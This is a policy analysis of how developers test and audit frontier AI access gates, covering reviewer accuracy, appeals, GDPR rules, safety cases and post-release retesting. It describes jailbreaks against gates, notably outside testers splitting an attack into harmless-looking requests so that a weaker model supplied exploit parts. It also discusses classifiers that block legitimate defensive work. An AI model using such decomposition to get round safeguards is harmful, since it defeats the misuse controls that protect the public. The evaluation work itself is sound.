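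### Group data and privacy

A developer can usually detect the language of a request and look up the country where a customer pays. It normally doesn't know a user's ethnicity, and if it asked, the data could leak, a government could demand it, or the developer could use it to treat people differently. European law also gives special protection to data about ethnicity and religion.

Guessing users' ethnicity from their names or writing style avoids having to ask them, but it produces sensitive data without their agreement. The guesses will often be wrong, and putting users in the wrong groups makes a real difference between the groups look smaller.

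The developer could ask a sample of volunteers which groups they belong to and have an independent organisation hold their answers. The developer would send that organisation each volunteer's number of wrongful stops and receive only the rate for each group. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a person can be identifiable in a small group if, for example, they are the only vaccine researcher from a particular country.

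Randomised answers offer stronger protection. Each volunteer privately flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the volunteer belongs to the group. But this also makes differences much harder to detect. If the group makes up 10% of users, only about 18% of those who say "yes" belong to it. Detecting the same doubling from 0.05% to 0.10% would take about a million requests from people who said "yes" and a million from people who said "no".

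Paired requests avoid most of these problems because the auditor writes the requests and needs no data about real users. A developer could run such a test before each release and collect group data only to investigate differences that the test can't explain.

### Has anyone audited a frontier gate?

Neither developers nor outsiders appear to have published a fairness audit of a frontier access gate. The closest evidence concerns the models' own refusals. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in how the model handled harmful requests across seven languages, which include Hindi but no African or Southeast Asian language. Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 on harmless requests in seven languages also excluded the gate's classifiers.

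## When should a person decide, and how good are those decisions?

A developer can send the cases its classifier handles badly to individual review, in which a person looks at the facts of one user's case. The reviewer can phone the user's employer or read the user's contract, which a classifier that scores text cannot do. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

### Sending the middle to a person

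In the simplest design, the classifier has two thresholds. The gate allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the rule for pattern recognition, which is that a program should classify a case only when its most likely answer is probable enough, and hand back the others. Engineers call this the reject option.

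For a gate, the thresholds depend on three costs: F for a wrongful stop, M for a miss and R for a review. If a request has probability p of being malicious, letting it through costs p × M on average and stopping it costs (1 − p) × F. A review costs R, assuming the reviewer always gets the answer right. Review is therefore the cheapest choice when

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If a wrongful stop costs a user $1 of lost time, as guessed earlier, and a ten-minute review costs $10, no value of p meets the condition, because the review costs more than the mistake it could prevent. Mistakes about accounts cost much more. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an engineer $2,000 of work, an attacker who keeps an account does $100,000 of damage on average, and a careful review costs $100. A person should then review every account whose chance of being malicious is between 0.1% and 95%.

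Chow's rule gives people the cases that the classifier is unsure about, but people may be no better at those. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describe classifiers trained to also account for the person's likely accuracy. In the second paper, "ask the expert" is one more answer that the classifier can give, and the training cases include the expert's own decisions. Such training needs many cases where the correct answer is known, and developers probably have few confirmed attacks to learn from.

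If nine authorised testers and one intruder send the same request for administrator access, a reviewer who sees only the text can't pick out the intruder any better than a classifier can. Sending her the case helps only if she can get more evidence, for example by checking the account's history or calling the system's owner.

### The workload

In the worked example with 10 million requests a day, the gate stops about 5,100, of which 95 are malicious. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 850 hours a day. At six hours of reviewing per shift, the developer would need about 142 reviewers every day, which would require roughly 200 employees to cover weekends. They would spend almost nine hours reviewing for every malicious request stopped.

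A small staff shortage would soon cause long delays. If the reviewers could work only 800 hours a day, the backlog would grow by 300 cases a day, and after a month a new case would wait nearly two days. An engineer responding to a break-in or a coding agent halfway through a job can't wait that long, though a patient attacker can. Fallback makes the delay less harmful because the user has the weaker model's answer in the meantime.

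Reviewing accounts takes much less time than reviewing every flag. If 300 accounts each collect at least ten flags in a week, spending an hour on each account takes 300 hours, while reviewing all of that week's flags takes 5,950. The reviewer can also see a pattern of use and ask the customer for documents, and her decision lasts. If the reviewer confirms that the engineer tests her own company's software, the developer can loosen the safeguards on the engineer's account and avoid most of her later flags.

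But an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer may never be flagged ten times. For capabilities where one answer could be catastrophic, the automated stop must remain, and reviewers can decide only whether to grant access in advance or restore it afterwards. Advance review can also be slow, and Anthropic warns that high demand is making reviews for Red Team Access take longer than its two-week target.

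### How often are reviewers wrong?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how accurate its reviewers are, so the evidence comes from other settings.

People often disagree about what is dangerous. For *WildGuard* (2024), Han, Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in a safety test. The labelers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was. Trained professionals can be inconsistent too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%.

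People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People reviewing the gate's flags would be looking for similarly rare targets, since fewer than 1 in 50 flagged requests would be malicious.

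If the reviewers also missed 30%, they would release about 28 of the 95 malicious requests that the gate had caught. If they correctly released 4,750 of the 5,000 legitimate requests the gate had stopped, they would release about 167 legitimate requests for each attack they let through. A developer that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop would still do better with no reviewers. At that ratio, reviewers would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 200 of the attacks to be worth having, even if they were unpaid. An expert with ten minutes per case should do better than volunteers glancing at pictures, but 1 in 200 is a hard standard to meet.

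Reviewers also tend to follow a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer who sees a danger score of 0.97 beside a request may likewise confirm the flag without much thought.

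*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable while shifting blame to the reviewer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

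Other evidence favours reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about the families, which again suggests that developers should give reviewers more than the flagged text and a score.

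### Checking the reviewers

A developer can measure its reviewers' miss rate by adding test cases to their queue. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers identified all of 600 planted attacks, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 0.5% of similar attacks. The test cases have to look like real ones. Some should be harmless requests that resemble attacks, because otherwise a reviewer who confirmed every flag would get a perfect score. Adding more attacks to the queue also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert.

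In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without knowing what the first decided. Reviewing a random 5% of the 5,100 flags this way would take about 43 hours of reviewers' time a day and would show how often reviewers agree. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer could release a request only if both reviewers approve it. If each reviewer missed 30% of attacks independently, both would miss 9%. In practice the figure would be higher, because a well-disguised attack is likely to fool both.

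The developer can also hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though people liked these designs least. Even with the score hidden, the reviewer can infer that the classifier flagged every case in her queue. Mixing in some requests that it didn't flag would weaken that clue, and might also reveal attacks that the gate missed.

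### Notice and reasons

Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its cyber and biology fallbacks were visible, but the model silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development. Users learned this from a 319-page system card, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some AI researchers objected to the restriction, and others to the secrecy.

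A day after the release, Anthropic said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologized for making "the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026). It kept the restriction, citing national security as one reason, so users got more information but no additional access.

Silently switching users to a weaker model harms legitimate users more than attackers. An engineer who doesn't know that a weaker model reviewed her code may trust its verdict that the code is safe. Secrecy does have some benefit, because an attacker who sees a notice knows at once that the attempt failed and can try another, whereas a silent downgrade may waste his time. But a determined attacker can often detect the downgrade from the quality of the answer.

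The developer can give a useful reason for blocking a request without showing attackers how to get past the gate. It could tell the engineer that a cyber classifier stopped her request and which model answered instead, without revealing her score or the words that raised it. She could then decide whether to rephrase the request, apply for verified access or complain.

### Where can users appeal?

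Both companies offer appeals against bans, in Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages, but users have fewer options when the gate stops a single request.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The gate stops one request | Feedback button | Feedback command in Codex; Daybreak members can contact support |
| Account warning | Email to the company | Appeal link or form |
| Temporary restriction | Review button for members of an organisation on hold | Appeal link in the suspension email |
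| Ban | Appeal form, after logging in to the banned account | Appeal link or form |
| Rejected application to the cyber programme | New application after seven days | No retry or appeal, as of August 2026 |

Anthropic says reports of wrongly blocked requests help it improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise users a decision on their own requests, as an appeal would. This is defensible for single requests, because for most mistakes a human decision would take more effort than the correction is worth.

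Rejection from a verification programme can affect months of someone's work. OpenAI said in August that verification for Daybreak "does not support retries or appeals" and that support staff could not override a result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, which helps honest people who forgot a document but also gives fraudsters more attempts. An appeal to a person who has to consider new evidence would help honest applicants while benefiting fraudsters less.

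Users can't easily tell whether a person reads their appeals. In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the CVs of offensive-security specialists, then receiving a standard rejection message on appeal. Another user reports, in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, that a rejection arrived within seconds. A person could review a case and then send a standard message, but nobody can properly review a case in a few seconds. A developer could resolve these doubts by publishing the share of appeals that a person decides and how long they take.

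### Why successful appeals don't reveal the false positive rate

Anthropic (2026) reports that from July to December 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3.3% of those appealed. The share was 2.9% in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2025).

The share of bans that were wrong could be lower or higher than 3.3%, depending on how many wrongly banned users appealed and how accurately reviewers judged their appeals. Nor is 3.3% the share of legitimate users who were wrongly banned. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and reviewers had judged every appeal correctly, only 1,700 bans would have been wrong, or 0.12% of the total. But many users don't appeal, and some reviewers may defer to the original decision. If 5% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers restored half of those accounts, Anthropic made 68,000 wrongful bans,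 or 4.7% of the total.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate users whom the company banned, so even 4.7% would not be that rate. If the company had 100 million legitimate accounts, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate would be about 0.07%. The same 1,700 reversals are therefore compatible with very different error rates. They also cover bans for every reason, including opening an account from an unsupported location, so they provide little evidence about cyber or biology safeguards.

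To estimate the share of wrongful bans, the developer would have to review a random sample of all bans, whether or not the users had appealed. The reviewers shouldn't know the outcome of any earlier appeal. Reviewing a second random sample, drawn from rejected appeals, would show whether appeals rarely succeed because the bans were correct or because reviewers are reluctant to overturn them.

### What European law requires

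Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, explains that a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

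A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person reviews it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank refused a loan after a credit agency gave the applicant a poor score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies automated identity checks might be making the decision if an AI developer nearly always follows its results. European regulators also expect human review to be meaningful and the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome. A reviewer who confirms almost every flag in a few seconds would probably not meet that standard.

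Whether refusing someone a model capability is significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what the user loses. Having one request answered by a slightly weaker model almost certainly isn't enough, but a long ban or rejected application that prevents an independent researcher from doing her job plausibly is. No court appears to have ruled on an AI access gate. The closest precedent may be a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. However, the drivers lost their income from Uber, while a researcher can often use another company's model.

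Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company that Anthropic rejects for Red Team Access can't rely on it, but an individual rejected for Defense Access might. If OpenAI automatically rejected an individual Daybreak applicant, and the rejection significantly affected her, a rule against appeals would be hard to reconcile with her right to contest the decision.

She might also be entitled to a meaningful explanation. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check for a phone contract (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A developer could similarly argue that an explanation would help attackers,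 but it might have to justify that claim to a regulator.

The European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, criticised the proposal for abandoning the current structure of a ban with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text from April that would keep that structure and clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a developer argue that it needs automated checks to offer a powerful model to millions of people.

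The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, their talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

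## What evidence should a developer have to show?

Even complete error rates for a gate don't establish whether a developer was right to release the model, because a 5% miss rate may be tolerable for one capability and reckless for another. Someone has to argue from the test results to the decision. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers put that argument in writing as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

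The simplest safety case, called an inability case, is that the model can't do anything dangerous. A developer that needs a gate can't argue this about the model itself, so it has to argue that the gate keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

For cyber, Anthropic makes something close to an inability case for Fable 5.1 with its gate on. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Opus 4.8 handled the requests and the scores were nearly identical to its own. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. That is reasonable for users who ask openly, but the requests in capability tests aren't disguised, so the results are no evidence about users who get past the classifiers.

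### Five steps and a worked example

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives developers a five-step plan:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which harm they should prevent and who might try to cause it.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Test them and record the evidence.
4. Plan how to keep testing after release.
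5. Argue that the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement in step 1.

The last step is the hardest. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through it for a hypothetical developer. The developer's main claim is that, with safeguards, its model does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a chosen limit. Three claims support it:

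- The model could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The safeguards, together with a promise to fix problems within a month, keep the risk from that route below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

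### From hours of testing to a risk estimate

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and paid testers try to get the guarded model to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). Each tester's results form a curve that shows how many requests she had got the model to fulfil after each hour of trying.

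Clymer and colleagues also have a way to account for bans. The main test doesn't ban anyone, because testers who keep losing their accounts find fewer jailbreaks. Instead, testers are notified when they would have lost an account, and time is added to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that delay determines how much time is added.

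The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* without the model and again with the guarded model, and the difference is the uplift.

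The gate affects only p(t), by making everything take longer. If some piece of work takes time t with an unguarded model, and getting past the gate adds time E, then

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

Suppose that 100 novices a year make an attempt. Sixty give up after one month, 30 after three months and 10 after six. Without the model, the three groups' chances of success are 0, 0.1% and 0.5%, which gives 0.08 expected successes a year. With an unguarded model, the chances are 0.2%, 2% and 5%, which gives 1.22.

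With a gate that doubles the time everything takes, six months of effort has the same 2% chance of success as three months with the unguarded model. Three months has the same chance as six weeks did, say 0.5%, and one month has none. The total is 0.35 successes a year, so the gate cuts the model's uplift from 1.14 to 0.27.

A different gate might hold for a month and then fall to a universal jailbreak that the attacker can reuse without further work. A six-month attempt then includes five months of work without an effective gate (say a 4% chance of success), and a three-month attempt includes two (say 1%). The total is 0.7 successes a year and the uplift is 0.62, more than twice as high as with the first gate. Yet the second gate would look stronger in a report that gave only the time to the first break, because attackers would get their first answers from the first gate within days. Developers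 should therefore publish the whole curve.

### The weakest step

The testers measure only the time it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the damage and the chances of success. If the number of attempts in the example were 10 or 1,000 instead of 100, the uplift would be 0.027 or 2.7 successes a year. Further testing of the gate would not narrow that range.

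Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

A developer can make its guess about the number of attempts easier to judge by calculating how many would reach the limit. If the limit is 0.1 extra successes a year and each attempt adds 0.0027, the model reaches the limit at about 37 attempts a year. Experts may not know the true number of attempts, but they can discuss whether 37 is plausible, and critics can see what the decision depends on.

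More seriously, the example covers only novices whose projects take weeks or months. For Astra's cyber gate, OpenAI also has to consider well-resourced attackers and stolen trusted accounts, so the claim that only novices matter would be false.

A developer should also have to show that it can respond to a jailbreak quickly enough. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. But in an OpenAI test, Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours and adapted it to the better-protected official release in another 12. A month is far too long to respond to an attacker with that ability. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question, so their example suits a gate against slow biological projects better than one against cyberattacks.

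### Duties to test and duties to publish

A rule can require a developer to test its gate, to publish the results, or both. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is mainly about testing. The Code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to test whether their safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, and to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. Signatories send their full report to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

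California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

US state legislators have also considered mandatory outside audits, whose value for a gate would depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its written framework could approve a company that ran every promised test and then ignored a 50% miss rate. To find out whether the gate works, an auditor would need to try new attacks and examine a sample of real requests, including some the gate let through.

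The companies' own policies add duties. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Astra needed safeguards even for use inside the company. Before the public release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received an internal Safeguards Report and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to regularly testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets the EU and California rules and covers its use of outside evaluators.

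Each company rates the danger of its own model, and that rating affects how much protection its policy requires. Anthropic's compliance framework has two cyber tiers, and the company puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower one because it hasn't yet seen the model develop novel attacks. The model wrote full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws, though the tests left out some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic chose to add strong safeguards anyway, but a less careful company could use a similar rating to justify weaker ones.

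All these rules are about severe harm. None appears to require a developer to report how often its gate blocks legitimate users, whether the gate's errors affect some groups more than others, or how often reviewers reverse its decisions.

### What the system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, usually published at release. The table below shows the evidence about the gates in the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra, both from September 2026. All of it comes from the developers, including the summaries of outsiders' results.

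| | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Block rates on defensive cyber work, compared with other Claude models | Share of defensive cyber tasks completed; 4.7% of harmless biology requests refused in an outside test |
| Misses | Essentially none on a fixed set of harmful cyber examples | Monitor results on deliberately hard cases; 17.1% of the biology requests that should be refused got through in an outside test |
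| Outside testing | Three named companies, with details of the tasks | Four unnamed companies for jailbreaks; SecureBio for biology |
| Group differences | No apparent figures for the gate | No apparent figures for the gate |
| Review outcomes | No apparent figures | Describes account reviews without results |

OpenAI's figures on legitimate work are the most informative. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's trusted access programme, it completed 92%, so few of the failures under standard safeguards were due to a lack of ability. The engineer who wants to show her managers a working exploit would almost always fail to get one without approval. Daybreak Blue also raised the completion rate for authorised attack simulations from 7.4% to 76.9%.

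OpenAI intends these blocks, as Anthropic intends those in its safety margin. But OpenAI reports task completion with and without approval, so readers can see how much the policy hinders defenders. Comparing Anthropic's models can show that Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but not how much more a vetted user would be able to do.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about disputed attacks. The outside company Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into harmless-looking requests that the policy allows. Four of those ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic does not treat these as failures of the gate, and expects that weaker models could do as well alone. A tester could check this by giving the same people only the weaker model, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.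 Still, it describes the cases in enough detail for a reader to disagree with its verdict. OpenAI reports only that its four testing companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria, so a reader can't tell whether they found similar borderline cases.

Neither card appears to report a false positive rate for ordinary traffic at the threshold in use, along with the number of requests and the labelling method. A developer that has run a trial on live traffic could calculate one from data it already holds. The last two rows of the table would also take little work to fill. For example, developers could report wrongful stops by language and the share of appeals that succeed.

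### When the gate changes after release

A system card describes a gate at one moment. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier in July and its biology classifier in August without changing the model's name, so the figures from June no longer described the gate in use.

Changes to access rules can also make a figure obsolete. OpenAI measured the 92% completion rate for Astra with Daybreak Blue in September. By the end of November, Blue alone no longer loosened the safeguards on Astra, so an approved individual would probably get a result much closer to the 2.4%. OpenAI's card has a dated change log, and its September entries record corrected health scores and revised alignment tests. A similar log for the gate, with each classifier's version number and the date of each change in threshold or policy, would let users and testers know which results still apply.

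Changing the model can also weaken a gate whose rules stay the same. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns they detect differ between models. A developer therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one model applies to a new one.

### Testing old gaps again

Retraining a classifier to stop a new attack can make it miss an old one. To detect this, developers run regression tests, which repeat every attack they have already fixed. In OpenAI's test with Astra, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks led to a working exploit.

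The developer should compare the old and new classifiers' results case by case. Suppose each stops 490 of the 500 attacks in the developer's archive, a recall of 98%. If the ten misses are all different, the new classifier lets through ten attacks that the old one stopped, perhaps including some that attackers have already read about. The archive should also contain harmless requests that earlier versions wrongly stopped, because each retraining may cause the classifier to stop them again.

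A classifier can pass these tests by learning the archived wording, so the developer needs variations that it never uses for training. The developer also has to compare models on the same version of a test. When Anthropic changed the tasks and the grader in its automated attack test, it ran the new version on Fable 5 and two other existing models as well as on Fable 5.1. Otherwise, a difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could have come from the changes to the test.

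### Running the new classifier silently

Regression tests cover only known cases. The developer can learn how a new classifier behaves on current traffic by running it alongside the live one without acting on its decisions. Reviewers then need to label only the requests on which the two disagree.

In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, the live classifier flags about 5,100 requests and catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones. Suppose the new classifier flags 5,000 requests, 4,000 of which the live one also flags. Reviewers label the 1,100 requests that only the live classifier flagged and find 33 malicious ones, and they find 11 among the 1,000 that only the new one flagged. The new classifier therefore catches 22 fewer malicious requests a day, and its recall is 73% instead of 95%. A developer that compared only the number of flags, which fell by 2%, would have missed this.

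The developer can calculate the 22 without knowing how many attacks both classifiers miss. But it learns nothing from that calculation about those attacks, or about how attackers will change their methods once the new classifier is live.

Outsiders can run a cruder comparison by repeating the same benchmark whenever a gate changes. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that the share of tasks in one benchmark that triggered the safeguards fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5. Such a test can reveal a large change in how much ordinary work a gate interrupts, but not how many attacks now get through.

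### When to test again

Developers should run a new test whenever they introduce a new classifier, threshold, model or access rule. They should also retest whenever they release a product that lets the model do more, such as a coding agent that can work for hours, or receive a credible report of a jailbreak.

Other changes come from users and attackers, and the developer has to watch for them. If a gate flags 5,100 requests on an average day, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 210. Traffic also varies with the day of the week and with product launches, so the developer should compare each day with similar days. A sudden rise might mean an attack, or a popular new tool whose harmless requests trigger the classifier. A fall could mean that legitimate users have given up or that attackers have found a way around the gate. Reviewers can't distinguish these causes from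 the count alone, but they can use it to decide when to investigate.

Attackers who get around the gate may not change the count, so Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep attacking it for as long as the model is available. They would also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk were about to exceed the limit, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

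Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. In June, it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This approach suits cyberattacks better than a one-month deadline. An outside tester could check the promise by submitting a new jailbreak on a Saturday night and timing the response.

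### Checking what the public can't see

Developers have good reasons to keep some results confidential. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, and so is a list of the topics or languages in which the classifier misses most attacks. OpenAI says it left details out of its public summary for this reason.

The argument for secrecy doesn't cover everything a developer might prefer to hide. An attacker gains very little from learning that 0.05% of ordinary requests are wrongly stopped, that reviewers reverse a tenth of bans, or how many hours outsiders spent testing and on which version of the gate. Developers could publish all of this and withhold only the prompts, the detailed scoring rules and the breakdown of misses.

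An outside evaluator can check the confidential part if she has enough access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle level, she gets some of the model's internal data and substantial information about the model. At the highest, she can inspect the model fully and retrain it. The lowest level is of limited use for testing a gate because she may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier refused a request. She also needs enough time. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

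Giving testers more access also creates risks, because they could leak a classifier's weaknesses, misuse an unguarded model, or carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything testers open, and rooms where they can read documents but not take them away.

The tester also needs to know that the developer hasn't changed the evidence. Before she arrives, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its confidential report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. She can then check the report she receives against the fingerprint and try to reproduce the report's main results on new cases. If the developer claims to catch 95% of certain kinds of attack, 200 new attacks of the same kinds should produce about 10 misses. Finding 25 would be very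 strong evidence against the claim, because if the claim were true, that many misses would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The tester could publish that conclusion without revealing any of the attacks.

Outside researchers who test a safeguard have to be free to publish their conclusions in their own words. For Fable 5's safeguards, the public seems to have only Anthropic's summary of what CAISI's researchers concluded. A one-page statement from the researchers listing what they tested, for how long, and what they couldn't examine would have been much better evidence.
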